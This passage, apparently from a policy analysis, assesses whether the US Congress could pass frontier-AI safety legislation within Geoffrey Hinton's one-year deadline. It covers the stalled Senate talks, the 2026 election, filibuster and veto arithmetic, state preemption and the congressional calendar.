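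Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also posted a plan to certify new models, create a federal agency, and set criminal penalties for companies. It is closer to what Hinton wants than anything in the table, except perhaps the Senate draft, but in September it was a list of ideas rather than a bill.

### How the Senate talks stalled

Reports on the plan from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar became less optimistic within about a day. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. By September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead".

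The senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and so did the companies. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. AI chief executives had publicly agreed that weekend that rules were needed, but this had not led to agreement on any particular rule.

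Republican leaders weren't pushing hard either. Thune told reporters on September 15 that he thought the bill was the right approach but would have to see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon's resignation.

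On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks had stalled. No committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

That day the White House produced an alternative. AI executives signed a commitment to a set of safety values, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Courts can't enforce a moral obligation. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at a hearing the next day that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough.

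Hawley had called that hearing and used it to promote another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most of the other Republicans present talked about competing with China. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, recommended evaluating models during development and during companies' internal use, which pre-release testing misses.

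Another witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, pointed out that some accountability doesn't have to wait for Congress. People can already sue under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law is less useful because some hacking offences require proof of intent and were written with human hackers in mind.

### A new majority in January

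The November 3 election changed who will write the next bill. Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a November 19 letter that Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many voters feared superintelligence and how many feared higher electricity bills. Members of Congress could reasonably respond to those voters with a law about power prices, without regulating frontier models.

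The Democrats then began arguing over who should lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. Hickenlooper wanted independent evaluation of models, rules on cyber and biological risks, and a select committee. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied with a plan to pass bipartisan bills, set up a joint committee and strengthen existing oversight. Among other things, his proposed laws would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks they create.

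In the House, Greg Casar has made a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's November article on the narrower version of his and Sanders's bill. Sanders hasn't narrowed his demands. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

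Hickenlooper's letter may matter more for Hinton, because it suggests that the idea of banning AI from improving itself has spread beyond the sponsors of the outright ban. But "consider" is a cautious word, and neither senator's plan contains a date.

The push for new committees could use up much of Hinton's year. Lieu had already proposed one to House Democratic leaders in September, and Paul's counter-offer to Kennedy was also a committee. The House created a select committee on climate change in January 2019, and it published its main report almost 18 months later, at the end of June 2020. At the same pace, an AI committee that started in January 2027 would report in the middle of 2028. That is a problem only if Congress waits for the report. Van Hollen and Hickenlooper both want legislation as well, and the existing committees could write it in the meantime.

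The Commerce Committee is the obvious place for Congress to act. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, is in line to become chair. She had stayed out of the Thune talks and opposed a light-touch law. On October 7 she published her own AI principles, including federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Two weeks later, on December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described preventing those harms as a goal.

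### Did the briefing change a vote or a bill?

None of the coverage credits Hinton's briefing with affecting these bills. There was hardly a vote it could have changed, because Paul's objection ended Kennedy's request and the other bills never reached the Senate floor.

The dates also make it unlikely that the briefing inspired any of the main proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was a year old, and Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft in June. The senators' duty-of-care draft was already circulating among lobbyists by September 10, and Kennedy had announced his plan before Hinton spoke. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) that Lieu's office published is dated July 13, six days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong at Hugging Face, so even that incident, the summer's most famous, came too late to have inspired the bill.

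When members explained their urgency, they cited reasons other than Hinton's warning. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking incidents in their letter. Solender attributed the sudden cooperation between the parties to the warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Hickenlooper mentioned "AI experts" without naming any.

Cantwell's framework is the most likely example of the briefing's influence, because it appeared three weeks later and gives the government a role in testing. But she had already called for independent testing on the Senate floor on September 15, the day before the briefing. If she attended, Hinton may have strengthened a view she already held.

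A closed meeting could still have influenced someone who never mentioned it. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a research group on AI policy, think the Senate made a serious mistake in 2023 by doing so much of its AI work in private, and they want the next leader to do it in public. Their complaint is about Schumer's meetings, but it partly applies to Sanders's too, because if Hinton's arguments did persuade a senator, nobody outside the meeting can tell which ones did.

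### Sixty votes, a veto and the states

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a refusal by opponents to end debate. With 56 seats and no defections, Democrats would need four Republicans. Hawley is an obvious one, and Kennedy might be another if the bill resembled his own. Even with both, Democrats would be two votes short. They could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill.

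A veto is the larger obstacle. Overriding one takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If 56 Democratic senators supported the bill, they would need eleven Republicans to override a veto, compared with four to end a filibuster. With 53 Democrats, an override would take fourteen Republicans.

Congress has overridden a Trump veto before. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from being sued over what their users post. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, by 81 votes to 13 in the Senate. Republicans were willing to defy him over a bill that paid the troops. An AI safety law would have a better chance as part of a bill like that than on its own.

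In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto, arguing that it could force Democrats to settle for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Democrats may well settle for light rules, but a rule light enough for Trump to sign might be too light to stop a company from letting AI improve itself, which is the danger behind Hinton's deadline.

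The parties also disagree over whether a federal law should override state ones. AI companies want one national rule instead of 50. Safety groups worry that states will lose the power to pass strong laws and get a weak federal law in return. One group made a similar complaint about the FRONTIER draft, saying it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cantwell has taken a middle position and opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak.

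Each side is asking for something that would lose votes on the other. Opposition to blocking state AI rules was strong in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules for only three years, but the timing is awkward for anyone who accepts Hinton's forecast. If Trump signed the act in the summer of 2027, the override would last until the summer of 2030, which covers the years in which Hinton says many researchers expect superintelligence. Congress could strengthen the federal rules in that time, but if it didn't, states couldn't fill the gap.

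### What is left of the year

All pending bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committees have to start over. This has already happened to Thune and Klobuchar, whose current draft builds on a bill that got through committee in the last Congress but expired when that Congress ended.

Counting from the day of the briefing, Hinton's year divides like this:

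| Period | Days | Majority | What could happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 16 to November 3, 2026 | 48 | Republican | Very little; the House was away for most of it |
| November 3, 2026 to January 3, 2027 | 61 | Republican | A late deal, or an addition to another bill |
| January 3 to September 16, 2027 | 256 | Democratic | New bills, hearings and votes |

On December 5, 285 days of Hinton's year remained, but only 29 of them fell in the lame-duck session. Congress normally leaves for Christmas, so that left two or three working weeks. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before those days run out, he can kill the bill by not signing it. Trump could do this to any bill that reached him after about December 22, and Congress could not override him.

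Republicans might prefer to settle now, while they can still insist on overriding state laws, but Democrats have a reason to wait because they will have more power in January. Cruz doesn't seem to have held the markup he mentioned.

That leaves 2027, when Congress will have roughly 26 working weeks between January 3 and September 16 if it takes its usual breaks, which include most of August and about six shorter recesses before that. Senators usually vote on about four days of a working week, which gives them around 100 days. They will need those days for nominations, the budget and everything else the new majority has promised, as well as for AI legislation.

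Congress has acted in less than a year before. Solender notes that the parties still manage to cooperate in crises. One example is the gun safety law of 2022, which President Biden signed 32 days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. But another example, the semiconductor law of the same year, took 14 months from the Senate's first vote on a version of it.

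Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, four months after they introduced it in that Congress. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the procedure that failed for Kennedy.

In all three cases the president wanted to sign, and Trump's wife had campaigned for the Take It Down Act. Whether Congress can meet Hinton's deadline therefore depends more on political support than on the number of weeks. A hundred voting days are plenty for a short bill that Trump accepts, but probably too few for one that has to win over eleven Republican senators.

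The limit Congress is most likely to pass is a law making the Commerce Department's voluntary AI reviews mandatory. Trump's own officials already run these reviews, so the department wouldn't have to start a testing programme from scratch, and Hawley has asked for something similar. A general pause or a ban on superintelligence would require Trump to change his mind, or a shock large enough to change the minds of other Republicans.

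Even then, the limits might not take effect as soon as the law passes. If Hinton's year is the time Congress has to pass a law, a vote in July 2027 would be soon enough. If the limits have to be working by September 2027, only a law that uses existing staff and tests has a realistic chance of meeting that date. A new agency would almost certainly not be ready by then, even if Congress created it in January 2027.
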